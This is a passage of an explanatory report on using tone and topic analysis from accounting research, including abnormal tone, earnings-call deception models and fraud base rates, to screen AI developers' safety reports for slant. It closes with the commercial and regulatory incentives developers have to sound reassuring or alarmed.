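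Over the three days around the announcement, shares in the group with the highest abnormal tone returned 0.59 percentage points more than shares in the lowest group. They then returned 2.12 points less over the next 60 trading days and 3.84 points less over the next 120. Abnormal tone did not reliably predict returns in the third or fourth quarter after the release. Huang and colleagues infer that the language misled investors at first, and that prices corrected as worse results came in.

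An overreaction during those three days can explain only a small part of the later fall, which was more than six times the initial rise. Investors may have already overvalued these companies before the release, or the companies may have differed in some way that the controls missed.

### What the negative sign rules out

Managers often know things that accounting rules keep out of the accounts. For example, a company may be close to signing a large contract but unable to book the revenue yet. An honest manager could hint at this by making the earnings release more positive than the current figures justify. The release would then have a high abnormal tone without being misleading.

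If managers use extra optimism to pass on good news, better results should follow, whereas worse results should follow if they use it to cover up bad news. Huang and colleagues found worse results. They argue that this is enough to reject the idea that abnormal tone informs investors, because no manager would use cheerful language to signal that earnings are about to fall.

Their argument works for the average release. Many individual managers may still have been hinting truthfully at good news, provided that others outweighed them.

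The negative sign also fits honest overconfidence, which would produce glowing releases followed by disappointing results. Huang and colleagues accept this, and list managers' own biased estimates among the things abnormal tone could contain. The evidence on acquisitions doesn't rule out overconfidence either, since an overconfident chief executive would probably also be keener to buy other companies. The drop in tone when executives are about to receive options is harder to explain by overconfidence. But in a further test that included all the incentives together, only the option result lost its statistical significance.

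The motive may not matter much to someone screening safety reports, since a slanted report needs a closer reading whether or not its writers believed it, but it would matter a great deal to anyone accusing a developer of deception.

### Studies that found the opposite

Earlier research on press releases reached a more favorable conclusion about managers. According to Rahman's *Discretionary Tone, Annual Earnings and Market Returns* (2019), Davis, Piger and Sedor found in 2012 that more optimistic quarterly releases preceded higher earnings. They reasoned that truthful disclosure benefits managers on average.

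Demers and Vega, in *Soft Information in Earnings Announcements*, studied more than 20,000 quarterly earnings releases from 1998 to 2006. They measured optimism with Diction, the general-purpose program, by adding up words of praise, satisfaction and inspiration and subtracting words of blame, hardship and denial. Unexpected optimism was associated with higher returns at the announcement, and prices then kept rising for weeks. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that prices fell back. In a later version of their work, Demers and Vega found that optimism predicted higher earnings.

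Demers and Vega explain this by reputation. Managers deal with the same investors every quarter, and they may later lose what they gained from an exaggeration because investors no longer believe them. Consistent with this, optimism moved prices more at companies that many analysts and journalists follow, where an exaggeration is more likely to hurt the manager later.

Huang and colleagues offer several reasons for the difference:

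- They used annual releases, and the other two studies used quarterly ones.
- They drew on two newswires instead of one, which gave them almost twice as many different companies.
- Demers and Vega dropped announcements that came within two weeks of news about a dividend or an acquisition. Those are some of the cases in which managers have most to gain from a good impression.
- The other studies used tone itself or the change in tone, which still contains information about the company's real performance. Huang and colleagues had removed that part.

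The last reason, the choice of measure, can explain only a little of the disagreement, though it sounds like the most important. The 13 facts in the tone model account for only 4.41% of the variation in tone, so what remains after removing them has a correlation of about 0.98 with the raw tone score. The two measures would therefore rank press releases almost identically. Huang and colleagues also tried the change in tone on their own sample and found that it had no relation to later earnings or returns. If the choice of measure were the whole explanation, they should have got the positive results that others reported. Differences in the documents or the word lists probably account for a good part of the disagreement.

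Rahman's work suggests that timing matters. Between 2007 and 2014, companies listed in the United Kingdom had to publish a short trading update, called an interim management statement, in the first and third quarters of their financial year, but the rules left the content largely up to them. In an earlier version of the research, *The Information Content of Discretionary Tone in Interim Management Statements*, Rahman (2017) read 1,032 of these updates by hand, labelled every statement in them as positive, neutral or negative, and applied the tone model of Huang and colleagues.

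In the third quarter, high abnormal tone came before better earnings and cash flow at year-end. In the first quarter, it had no clear relation to year-end earnings. Rahman found no sign of deliberate deception in either quarter. The pattern was the same when word lists replaced the hand labels. Most of the useful information was in the negative statements. Companies that sounded gloomier in the third quarter than their figures warranted went on to report worse years.

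Rahman's explanation is that by the third quarter, managers know most of what will be in the annual results, which will be out within months, so they could easily avoid giving a false hint and would soon be caught if they gave one. An annual press release comes near the start of a new financial year, when managers know less about how that year will turn out and nobody can contradict them for a long time.

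The studies also differed in how far ahead they looked. Rahman mainly tested whether tone predicted results at the end of the same financial year, while Huang and colleagues looked one to three years ahead. Both could be right if managers are fairly honest about what investors will soon see and less careful about the rest. If so, a safety report is more likely to be slanted where outsiders won't be able to check its claims for years. But one of Rahman's results doesn't fit this explanation, because high abnormal tone in the third quarter was also followed by better cash flow one year later.

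### What else the residual contains

Abnormal tone is the part of tone that the model doesn't explain, which is more than 95% of the variation. The standard deviation of tone was 0.0071 before Huang and colleagues removed the expected part and 0.0068 afterwards. By the same figures, expected tone has a standard deviation of only about 0.0015, so in a 1,000-word release it differs by one or two words between an ordinary year and a distinctly good one.

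Some of the remaining 95% may be strategic optimism. The rest has several possible sources:

- **Style.** One company's press office likes "strong" and "excellent", and another's writes like an accountant.
- **Facts outside the model.** A factory fire will fill a release with negative words even if it has not yet affected earnings. Abnormal tone was still slightly correlated with research spending, which was not among the 13 variables, though adding it to the earnings tests made little difference.
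- **Private information,** as in the case of the unsigned contract.
- **Honest error** by managers who misjudge their own prospects.
- **Noise** from the word count itself, such as "loss" in a sentence about a loss that the company avoided.

Huang and colleagues tested whether abnormal tone reflects writing style by checking whether a company's abnormal tone in one year predicted its abnormal tone in the next. It hardly did, which they took as evidence against style, because a writing habit should persist. However, they ran a separate regression for each company and averaged the results. If each regression had its own constant, as is usual, the constant would absorb any consistent habit, so a company with the same abnormal tone every year would show no persistence. Pure noise would also show none. The result is therefore weaker evidence against style than it appears.

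The findings can still be right when explained variation is low, because a small strategic component can produce a real average effect across thousands of releases. But a high score for one document is then weak evidence of strategy, since style or an omitted fact could easily have produced it.

Abnormal tone also shares a weakness with discretionary accruals, the accounting measure that inspired it. Researchers estimate discretionary accruals in much the same way, by predicting accruals from sales and property and attributing the residual to managers. Huang and colleagues themselves say discretionary accruals are widely accepted to be "poor proxies of earnings management".

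Some of the results depend on the word list. With Elaine Henry's shorter financial list, abnormal tone no longer significantly predicted earnings or cash flow in any of the three years, although it was still associated with narrowly met targets, share issues and acquisitions. With an adapted version of the Harvard list, abnormal tone predicted lower earnings and cash flow in every year but had no significant relation to share issues or returns. The signs were always as Huang and colleagues expected. They correctly point out that even a result of zero counts against the idea that abnormal tone informs investors, but Rahman would classify the same result as noise.

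A more worrying test added managers' published earnings forecasts to the tone model. Only about a quarter of the sample had such forecasts, so weaker significance was expected, but the coefficients also shrank, from −0.30 to −0.12 for earnings one year ahead and from −0.60 to −0.03 for earnings three years ahead. A smaller sample makes estimates less precise but does not systematically pull them towards zero. Either companies that publish forecasts behave differently, or some of the apparently unjustified optimism was connected with forecasts that investors could already see.

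Scoring different kinds of statement separately might improve the measure. Chen, Song and Loi (2024), in *Strategic Forward-Looking Nonearnings Disclosure and Overinvestment*, applied the abnormal-tone measure to American companies' statements about the future, using 21,487 annual observations from 2003 to 2019. They sorted the statements into four kinds by whether each concerned earnings and whether it contained numbers. Only the abnormal tone of statements with no numbers and no mention of earnings, such as general remarks about strategy, was significantly related to overinvestment, meaning spending on projects beyond the level that serves shareholders. The link was stronger at companies with weaker oversight. Remarks like these are the hardest to disprove, and a score for the whole document mixes them with everything else.

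### Errors from running two regressions

Computing a residual in one regression and then trying to explain it in a second can also introduce statistical errors. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2018), in *Incorrect Inferences When Using Residuals as Dependent Variables*, showed that the usual way studies do this gives biased estimates and can produce both false positives and false negatives.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether companies write more cheerfully before they issue shares. Companies often issue shares after their share price has risen, so share issues and past returns tend to be correlated. The first regression includes past returns but not share issues, and therefore attributes to past returns all the cheerfulness that either could explain. Because this leaves too little cheerfulness in the residual, the second regression, which relates the residual to share issues, understates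 their effect.

Masschelein's *Generated Independent* illustrates this with simulated data. In one example, the two-step method gave an estimate of 0.94, while a single regression gave 1.29. Adding controls to the second step can push the error in the other direction. Over 1,000 simulated data sets in which the true effect was 1, the two-step method averaged 1.10 and the single regression 1.02. The two-step method also produced a significant result more often (21% of data sets, compared with 17%), which gives researchers a reason to prefer it despite its bias. Researchers can easily fix the problem by using a single regression with tone itself as the dependent variable and both the fundamentals and the suspected incentive as explanatory variables.

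This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Huang and colleagues, because their main tests use abnormal tone to predict something else. It does apply to their check with all the incentives together, where abnormal tone was the dependent variable. It would also apply to an obvious design for studying safety reports, which is to compute each report's abnormal tone and then test whether it rises when a developer is under commercial pressure.

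Using a residual as a predictor can make results look stronger than they are. Chen, Hribar and Melessa (2023), in *Standard Error Biases When Using Generated Regressors in Accounting Research*, found that when a predictor is estimated in an earlier regression, its estimated effect is generally sound but can look more precise than it is. The problem is clearest for predicted values, such as expected tone, and it is less certain how far it extends to abnormal tone. Jennings, Kim and colleagues, in *Measurement error, fixed effects, and false positives in accounting research*, add that a noisy measure can create false positives, although researchers often assume that noise only hides real effects. This risk is greater when a regression includes a separate constant for each of many groups. Huang and colleagues included constants for industries and years but not for individual companies, so any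 overstatement of significance may be modest. Their first-year cash-flow result, with a t-statistic of −3.16, could remain significant after some correction. Their earnings results for years two and three were not significant at the 5% level even before any correction.

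## What tone has predicted about misreporting

To test whether tone predicts false reports, researchers need cases in which somebody later challenged or corrected the report. A fall in profits after a cheerful press release is not enough, because the company may have had a bad year. Researchers have mostly used shareholder lawsuits, restatements and SEC enforcement actions.

None of these is clear evidence of deception. Dechow and colleagues (2011) point out that lawsuits cluster at companies whose share price fell sharply, and that restatements often correct mistakes that may have been honest. An enforcement action is better evidence of intent, but companies typically neither admit nor deny what the SEC alleges, and the SEC lacks the resources to pursue every case.

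### Lawsuits

Loughran and McDonald tried their word lists on 35,992 10-Ks filed between January 1994 and September 2004. For 585 of them (1.63%), shareholders sued the company for alleged accounting fraud, either within a year after the filing or over a period that included the filing date. Enron was one of these companies. They ran a second test on 17,143 10-Ks from 2001 to 2005, of which 708 came from companies that disclosed a "material weakness" within the next 18 months. A material weakness is a gap in internal controls that could let a significant accounting error go unnoticed.

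The table gives z-statistics, which can be read like the t-statistics in earlier tables. A positive value means companies that used more of these words were more likely to be sued or to disclose a weakness.

| Word list | Fraud suits, simple proportions | Fraud suits, tf.idf weights | Weak controls, simple proportions | Weak controls, tf.idf weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 1.20 | 2.85 | 3.95 | 5.10 |
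| Positive | −0.34 | 1.69 | −0.51 | 3.94 |
| Uncertain | 1.42 | 2.43 | −0.61 | 2.97 |
| Litigious | 0.00 | 3.34 | 0.36 | 3.56 |
| Strong modal | 0.03 | 1.11 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
| Weak modal | −1.94 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.65 |

No word list was significantly related to fraud suits when measured by simple proportions. When rare words were given more weight, the relation became significant for negative, uncertain and litigious words, but positive words still fell short of the usual 5% level.

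Companies accused of fraud had used more negative language than others, so a reviewer looking for excessive optimism in the most positive 10-Ks would probably have missed them. Loughran and McDonald hadn't known which result to expect, since a company in trouble might admit its problems or its managers might hide them.

Tone was more strongly associated with later disclosures of weak controls, but the result is harder to interpret. When words were weighted, both positive and negative words were associated with these disclosures, so subtracting one score from the other would have cancelled much of the signal. Filing length may partly explain this. The weighted score increases with each different listed word, so a long filing with a varied vocabulary tends to score high on every list. Simple proportions avoid that problem, and when they were used, only negative words and strong modal words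 such as "always" and "must" were significant.

Rogers, Van Buskirk and Zechman (2011), in *Disclosure Tone and Shareholder Litigation*, found that companies facing lawsuits sounded unusually optimistic, which Loughran and McDonald had not found. They started with 165 federal suits from 2003 to 2008 in which shareholders alleged that misleading statements had affected the share price. According to strategy+business' *Rosy Talk Makes Shareholders See Red*, they first read 20 of the complaints to see which statements the shareholders had relied on, and 18 mentioned earnings announcements. They then paired each sued company with an unsued company of similar size and performance in the same industry. They used three word lists to score 628 announcements from the sued companies and 625 from the companies paired with them.

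A one-standard-deviation increase in optimism was associated with a 75.9% higher likelihood of a lawsuit. This effect is far larger than any Huang and colleagues found, but it comes from a sample chosen so that half the companies had been sued. According to *Getting Back to the Source*, shareholders sue around 2% of companies in a given year. If the same proportional increase held for all listed companies, it would raise that rate to about 3.5%.

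A lawsuit is also an odd test of whether a statement was false, because optimistic wording helps cause the lawsuit. Shareholders' lawyers need to quote something that raised investors' expectations. In 91% of the announcements that Rogers and colleagues analysed, the passages the lawyers had quoted were much more optimistic than the rest. A company that announced the same results in flat prose would give lawyers less to quote. So optimism could predict lawsuits even if the sued companies had been no less truthful than the companies they were matched with. Courts rarely settle whether the statements were false, because such cases are unlikely to reach trial, as Rogers notes in *Upbeat Words in Earnings Statements Can Get You Sued, Research Shows* (2012). Rogers and colleagues say they did not set out to show whether managers had misled investors intentionally or recklessly.

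The result on insider selling looks more like evidence of intent. Executives who praise their company while selling unusual amounts of its shares are acting as if they don't believe what they say, and this combination was associated with a higher risk of being sued, while selling alone was not. But the same problem applies here, because courts accept unusual selling as evidence that managers knew of wrongdoing, so lawyers look for it.

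The D&O Diary's *Use of Optimistic Language in Public Disclosure Statements* (2012) suggests that insurers who cover directors and officers against such suits could use unusual optimism to identify risky companies, though they would first need a way to decide what counts as unusual. Insurers can ignore the question of who lied because they care about the lawsuit itself, but someone checking a safety report has to answer it.

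Loughran and McDonald found gloom in 10-Ks, while Rogers and colleagues found optimism in earnings releases, which give managers more freedom. The two teams also used different lawsuits. Loughran and McDonald searched for complaints that mentioned "GAAP" (the American accounting rules) and "Restatement", whereas Rogers and colleagues left out suits over restatements. The first sample is mostly about false figures and the second about overly optimistic statements. Tone would plausibly be a better guide to the second kind, since a company can report a false number without using cheerful language.

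### Restatements

Restatements have an advantage over lawsuits because the company itself concedes that its accounts were wrong. Huang and colleagues kept only restatements that involved irregularities, meaning signs of deliberate manipulation, and tested whether abnormal tone in an earnings press release predicted one.

Abnormal tone did not predict restatements within one year of the release. Within two years, one standard deviation more abnormal tone raised the odds of a restatement by 11.3% (p = 0.038). Within three years, it raised them by 9.8%, which was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.076). Huang and colleagues suggest that the one-year result was weaker because restatements take time to come out. There were also only 182 restatements within one year, compared with 460 within three.

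An average of 4.84% of the companies restated within three years, and 9.8% higher odds would raise that to about 5.3%. For a release two standard deviations more positive than expected, the chance of a restatement would still be only about 5.8%. Tone was a weak predictor, but it did better than discretionary accruals, the standard accounting measure of massaged profits. In the same regressions, accruals had no significant relation to restatements over any of the three periods.

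Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, tried to predict restatements from what executives said on earnings calls. They extracted everything said by the chief executive and the chief financial officer from 29,663 transcripts of American calls from September 2003 to May 2007. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious restatement of that quarter's results, and they used four definitions of "serious". The loosest included restatements accompanied by, for example, a late filing or a change of auditor, and covered about 14% of calls. The strictest required an SEC enforcement action alleging fraud or a material misstatement, and covered 1.6% of the chief executives' calls and 1.7% of the chief financial officers'.

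The labels depend on the assumption that these executives knew the figures were wrong when they spoke. That assumption seems fair for the cases the SEC pursued but much weaker for a company that changed its auditor.

Larcker and Zakolyukina counted 19 features of each executive's speech, mostly categories of words, and fitted a model to predict whether a call was labelled deceptive. They tested it on calls they had held back. Their main measure was how often the model gave a randomly chosen deceptive call a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Under the strictest definition of deception, the model got 63% for chief executives and 67% for finance chiefs. Under the loosest, it got 57% and 58%. It did at least as well as several models built on accounting figures, including a commercial risk score.

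The model may be somewhat less accurate than these results suggest. The researchers divided the calls at random, so the same executive's calls could appear in both the training and test data. When a company restated a whole year, all four quarters were labeled deceptive. The model could therefore do well partly by recognizing how particular executives talk.

The words that mattered don't add up to a simple story about tone:

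- Chief executives on deceptive calls used more extremely positive words, such as "fantastic", and fewer words expressing anxiety.
- Finance chiefs on deceptive calls didn't use more extremely positive words. They used more negations and, under the strictest definition, more extremely negative words.
- Both appealed more often to general knowledge, with phrases like "you know" and "everybody knows".
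- Both tended to use fewer ordinary positive words, though the evidence was stronger for finance chiefs.

A normal tone score counts "good" and "fantastic" alike, but deceptive chief executives tended to use fewer ordinary positive words and more extreme ones. Under the strictest definition, 29 more extremely positive words in a contribution of typical length (2,902 words) multiplied the odds of deception by 3.5. Chief executives used only 21 such words on average, so an increase of one standard deviation, about ten words, is more realistic and would raise the odds by roughly half.

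Larcker and Zakolyukina's models did about equally well whether they were built on executives' prepared remarks or their unscripted answers, though the researchers had expected the answers to be more revealing. This is mildly encouraging for applying the idea to written reports. However, the researchers suspect that executives reading a script still fall back on their own way of speaking, which a 200-page document with many authors would not preserve.

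### What companies choose to write about

Brown, Crowley and Elliott (2020) argue in *What Are You Saying?* that the subjects a company dwells on are a better clue to misreporting than how it sounds. They identified 10-Ks with intentional misreporting in three ways: SEC enforcement actions (505 filings), restatements involving irregularities (527) and amended 10-Ks that mentioned fraud, irregularities or an investigation (697).

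In simple comparisons of word shares, the tone of a 10-K was a poor predictor of misreporting. Positive words made up 0.62% of the misreported filings in the SEC sample and 0.64% of the others, and the difference was not significant in any of the three samples. The share of negative words differed in only one sample, where it was 1.61% in filings that companies later amended and 1.29% in the rest, so the misreported filings were again more negative. These averages don't adjust for company performance, so they don't test abnormal tone.

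Brown and colleagues measured subject matter using latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents, such as "merger", "acquisition" and "shareholders", and treats each group as a topic. It then estimates what share of each filing is about each topic. Researchers don't need to specify the topics in advance, but someone has to examine the word groups afterwards and name them.

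Brown and colleagues used a stricter test than Larcker and Zakolyukina. They fitted their models on five years of filings and then predicted misreporting in the following year, as a regulator would have to. The table uses the same measure of success as before, on which guessing scores 50%.

| How the misreporting came to light | Financial variables | Topics | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC enforcement actions | 70.8% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
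| Restatements | 59.7% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Amended 10-Ks | 58.9% | 61.6% | 63.0% |

In each sample, adding topics to the financial variables significantly improved prediction. Adding them to a model that also included measures of writing style, such as sentence length, readability and the shares of positive and negative words, improved the classification of high-risk cases by up to 59% in the SEC sample and 50% in the restatement sample, but by only 6% for amended 10-Ks. Gies College of Business' *Topic analysis a strong predictor of financial misreporting* (2019) presents this as evidence that what companies say may matter more than how they say it.

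In the SEC sample, misreporting companies wrote more about mergers and share transactions and less about risks, cost commitments and credit agreements. Gerard Hoberg and Craig Lewis had found something similar in the MD&A, using a sample that the CFA Institute (2017) puts at more than 68,000 observations. According to Brown and colleagues' summary of the findings, companies that the SEC later acted against played up their performance while giving fewer figures about it, and said unusually little about difficulties in raising cash. A reviewer could check a safety report for the same pattern of more pages on achievements, fewer numbers and a shrinking section on risk.

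But several topics that were associated with misreporting in the early years were associated with honest reporting after about 2005. Richard Crowley, one of the researchers, considers it an advantage that the pattern changes yearly, because a company trying to evade the model can't know what the regulator will look for. He notes in *Predicting intentional accounting misreporting* (2020) that the SEC has adopted parts of the model. However, refitting it every year requires a steady supply of known cases of misreporting. Brown and colleagues had hundreds in each sample, and nobody has a comparable collection of safety reports known to be misleading.

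### Why most alarms would be false

Crowley's example of a success is the jewellery chain Zales. According to Lee, the topic model gave Zales a higher misreporting score than 97% of American public companies in every year from 2005 to 2009. But by definition, 3% of companies score that high every year, and if only a percent or two commit fraud, many of the high scorers must be innocent.

The same difficulty affects any search for something rare. Suppose a detector catches 70% of fraudulent filings (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80% of honest ones (its specificity). The share of its alarms that are right is

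share right = (sensitivity × fraud rate) / [(sensitivity × fraud rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fraud rate)]

Loughran and McDonald's sample shows what this means in practice. It had 585 filings from companies accused of fraud and 35,407 others.

- The detector flags 70% of the 585, which is about 410 filings.
- It also wrongly flags 20% of the 35,407, which is about 7,081 filings.
- Out of 7,491 alarms, 410 are right, or about 5.5%.

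The detector raises about 17 false alarms for every correct one. For even half of its flags to be correct while it still caught 70% of fraudulent filings, it would have to clear 98.8% of honest ones. If a second detector were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first's, a filing flagged by both would still have only about a 17% chance of being fraudulent.

This hypothetical detector is better than the real one Larcker and Zakolyukina built. The table shows how their model for finance chiefs performed under the strictest definition of deception, depending on how many calls it flagged.

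| Calls flagged | Deceptive calls caught | Honest calls wrongly flagged | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 71.7% | 49.5% | 2.5% |
| Top 30% | 54.4% | 29.6% | 3.1% |
| Top 10% | 27.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |

The model had to flag half of the honest calls to catch about 70% of the deceptive ones. Flagging only the tenth of calls with the highest scores made its flags more reliable, but it then missed nearly three-quarters of the deceptive calls. At that cutoff, 3.9% of the calls flagged by the model for chief executives were deceptive.

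Some of the false alarms may have been undiscovered frauds, so the true figures could be a little better than these, but they would have to be much better to support an accusation. Publishing the hypothetical detector's list as a list of suspected frauds would cast suspicion on more than 7,000 filings unconnected to any of the fraud suits.

The same numbers look good for screening. A regulator who read only the flagged filings would read about a fifth of the total, some 700 a year, and would see 70% of the fraud cases. About 5.5% of the flagged filings would be fraudulent, compared with 1.6% of all filings and about 0.6% of those left unread. Each false alarm would take up an hour or two of somebody's time.

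Slanted safety reports may well be more common than accounting fraud. If 30% of reports were badly slanted, 60% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Nobody knows the real share, and nobody has measured a detector's sensitivity or specificity on safety reports. Finding out either would require reports that careful readers had already judged.

### Environmental and sustainability reports

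Environmental reports resemble safety reports more closely than financial accounts do. A company describes the harm it might do and how it is addressing that harm. Much of the text is voluntary, and outsiders can sometimes compare it with measured data, such as emissions.

*The Language of US Corporate Environmental Disclosure* (Cho, Roberts and Patten, 2010) compared the tone of American companies' environmental disclosures with their environmental records. It used Diction, a general-purpose program, to score the environmental passages of their 10-Ks for optimism and certainty. Companies with worse records wrote more optimistically and with less certainty. This is a more direct test of slant than a fraud suit, because the text and the performance concern the same subject and nobody has to prove a lie. The study doesn't show why the tone differed. Companies with worse records may have more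 cleanup plans to describe, and such plans sound hopeful and are inherently uncertain.

Fear of lawsuits also seems to affect the wording. The Fashion Law's *Snapshot* describes research by Lijun Lei, Sydney Qing Shu and a colleague, which found that companies' disclosures about environmental, social and governance matters became more optimistic in tone, but no more extensive, when the expected cost of shareholder lawsuits fell. A weaker threat of lawsuits wouldn't obviously make the tone more optimistic if tone reflected only how well the companies were doing.

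Later researchers have paid more attention to vagueness. Julia Bingler, Mathias Kraus, Markus Leippold and Nicolas Webersinke used ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate-related text, to find companies' climate commitments and sort them into specific and unspecific ones. For example, "We will cut emissions from our factories by 30% by 2030" is specific, while "We are committed to a greener future" is unspecific. They call a high share of unspecific commitments "cheap talk". Across more than 14,000 annual reports from large companies between 2010 and 2020, more cheap talk was associated with faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage.

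This fits the earlier finding about overinvestment, where only vague, number-free statements about the future were a useful signal. Reviewers can act on vagueness more easily than on a tone score of 0.010, because they can point to the vague sentence and ask for a number.

It is less clear whether such programs can detect greenwashing, the practice of making a company look greener than it is. *Corporate Greenwashing Detection in Text*, a 2025 survey by Tom Calamai and colleagues, covers programs for many of the smaller tasks involved, such as finding passages about climate and judging whether a claim is specific. Researchers can measure how well a program recognizes a vague promise, but because labelled cases of greenwashing itself are scarce, they have little evidence of how often companies that make such promises are misleading anyone.

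## Incentives and rules that push tone up or down

The studies of lawsuits and restatements mostly looked for too much optimism. But managers sometimes benefit from a gloomy document, and securities law makes some documents gloomy regardless of what their authors want. AI developers also have reasons both to exaggerate danger and to play it down. A reviewer needs to know whether incentives and rules push a document's tone up or down before calling its score suspicious.

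### Cheerful press releases and gloomy filings

Average tone is +0.43% in earnings press releases and −0.64% in 10-Ks, a gap of about 11 words per thousand. That gap is about seven times as large as the difference a distinctly good year makes to the expected tone of a press release.

Huang and colleagues suggest that managers gain more and risk less by sounding positive in a press release than in a 10-K, because the release gets more attention and the 10-K is partly audited, follows accounting rules in much of its form, and is more likely to be used as evidence in court. They also cite a 2012 study by Davis and Tama-Sweet, which found that the MD&A (the managers' own account of the year) was more pessimistic than the press release when managers had strong reasons to care about the share price, and that pessimism in the MD&A predicted poor earnings. If these findings are right, some managers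 put bad news where investors react to it least.

The averages can't show how much of the gap comes from fear of lawsuits, because a 10-K also has to cover negative subjects, such as legal proceedings, that a press release can skip. Research on environmental and social disclosures is better evidence, because their tone became more optimistic when the expected cost of lawsuits fell, while their subject matter stayed the same.

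### Talking the share price down

A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed price, which companies often set at the market price on the day they grant the option. An executive about to receive options therefore gains from a low share price on that day. Suppose a chief executive gets 100,000 options when the shares cost $50. If the shares later rise to $60, the options are worth $1 million. If a gloomy announcement had pushed the price down to $48 on the grant date, they would be worth $1.2 million.

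Huang and colleagues tested whether press releases are less positive around such grants. They counted a grant as large if its value exceeded that year's median. When a release was one standard deviation less positive than expected, the odds of a large grant were 9.1% higher in the same year and 8.2% higher in the following year. About 14.6% of the companies made a large grant in the year of the release, so 9.1% higher odds would raise that share to about 15.7%.

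The result is shaky. It lost significance when Huang and colleagues tested all the incentives together. They also knew only the year of each grant, not the date, so some of the grants probably came before the release that was supposed to prepare for them. With Elaine Henry's word list, only the same-year result remained significant, and with the adapted Harvard list, neither result was significant at the 5% level.

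Later research by Quigley, Hubbard and colleagues examined a more relevant period, the weeks just before a stock option grant. According to a University of South Carolina summary, they found that chief executives released less positive information in those weeks, especially if they had low pay for their position or more freedom to act. The summary suggests granting shares instead of options, or making smaller grants more often, so that no single day matters as much.

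Once executives hold the options, they want the price to go up. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Tama-Sweet in which managers made press releases more optimistic before exercising options, but only when the risk of a lawsuit was low. *The Dark Side of Market Feedback* reports that chief executives whose pay is especially sensitive to swings in the share price were more likely to manage tone after high returns in their industry, and that those who did exercised more options. As Huang and colleagues had found, abnormal tone was associated with higher returns at the announcement and lower returns afterwards.

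So the same executive, with the same kind of pay, may want a gloomy release in one quarter and a glowing one in another. An analyst who scores tone without a calendar of grants, share sales and acquisitions would miss this, and the two effects could cancel out in an average over several years.

### What securities law does to the wording

No securities rule forbids a cheerful adjective. The rules affect tone indirectly, by making some kinds of statement riskier than others.

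The most general rule is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if that makes what the company did say misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The rule covers press releases, calls and interviews as well as filings. Shareholders who sue under it must show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* that shareholders can sue under this rule over half-truths but not over pure silence.

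Courts also tend to dismiss claims about vague praise, such as "we have an excellent team", on the ground that no reasonable investor relies on it. This makes vague optimism the least legally risky kind, which may help explain the earlier result linking it to overinvestment.

Under the "safe harbour" in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, shareholders generally cannot sue over a forward-looking statement if the company labels it as one and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The safe harbour doesn't cover statements about the past or present, and it doesn't stop the SEC from bringing its own case. It gives companies a reason to put hopeful forecasts and warnings in the same document. Counting negative words will make these warnings look like pessimism, although lawyers may have added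 them so that the company could keep the forecast.

Two further rules apply mainly to periodic reports:

- **Audit.** Besides auditing the financial statements, the accountant must read the rest of the annual report and consider whether it contradicts them.
- **Certification.** The chief executive and chief financial officer vouch for the report only as far as they know, but certifying one that they know to be false is a crime.

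Neither applies to an earnings press release. Companies often use these releases to emphasize profit measures they devised themselves, but the SEC requires them to give the standard measure equal prominence.

### What AI developers gain from reassurance

Safety reports have no option grants or earnings targets, but a developer still has plenty to gain from sounding reassuring, most obviously to customers. A bank that might build its customer service on a model wants to hear that the model is reliable and will still be available next year.

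In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that businesses "can't rely on something that could be switched off". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute expected customers to worry about future models from OpenAI and Google too. If customers became reluctant to sign contracts, revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI would suffer shortly before both were expected to sell shares to the public. A developer that describes its model as a threat to national security now has to consider that the government may restrict access to it.

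Release decisions are another source of pressure. Under a safety framework, finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold can oblige the developer to add expensive safeguards or delay the release. The staff who draft the report therefore work for a company that would much prefer one answer. This pressure may have eased a little because the commitments have become weaker. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* describes a review by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified thresholds. The less a threshold costs to cross, the less reason there is to deny having crossed it. (The panel called the changes "moving the goalposts".)

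Reassurance may also keep regulation light. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms of the White House's September agreement with developers as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a journalist's paraphrase, but it describes a government that would prefer developers not to raise much alarm.

### What they gain from alarm

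Developers can also benefit from sounding alarmed. Warning about their own products can earn them a reputation for candour, which outsiders reward to some extent. The Future of Life Institute bases its grades largely on what companies disclose, and Anthropic came first in the July 2026 edition, though only with a C+. Warnings can also influence policy. Anthropic has repeatedly called for more government intervention in AI, and evidence of danger supports that case.

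The most contested motive is advertising. A model that could break into a bank must be very capable, so warning about it also advertises its capability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made this charge about Anthropic's Mythos in an April 2026 podcast interview, saying it is "clearly incredible marketing" to announce that you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on people. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, so Altman has his own reasons for wanting people to discount Anthropic's warnings.

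Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, presents the warnings as a plain report of the evidence. In an essay published days before the export ban, he argued that regulators were moving too slowly and that Mythos had shown "very real risks to cyber security", which could disrupt finance and critical infrastructure. Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to certain US organizations on safety grounds. Giving up sales is stronger evidence of sincerity than an essay, although a restricted launch can also make a product more desirable.

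A company can have both motives, and we can't tell from the wording which one it had. A company that sincerely believed its model was dangerous would publish much the same sentences as one that only wanted to impress customers. Tests by outsiders give better evidence of whether the danger was real. If they find the abilities that the developer described, the warning was accurate, even if it also impressed customers.

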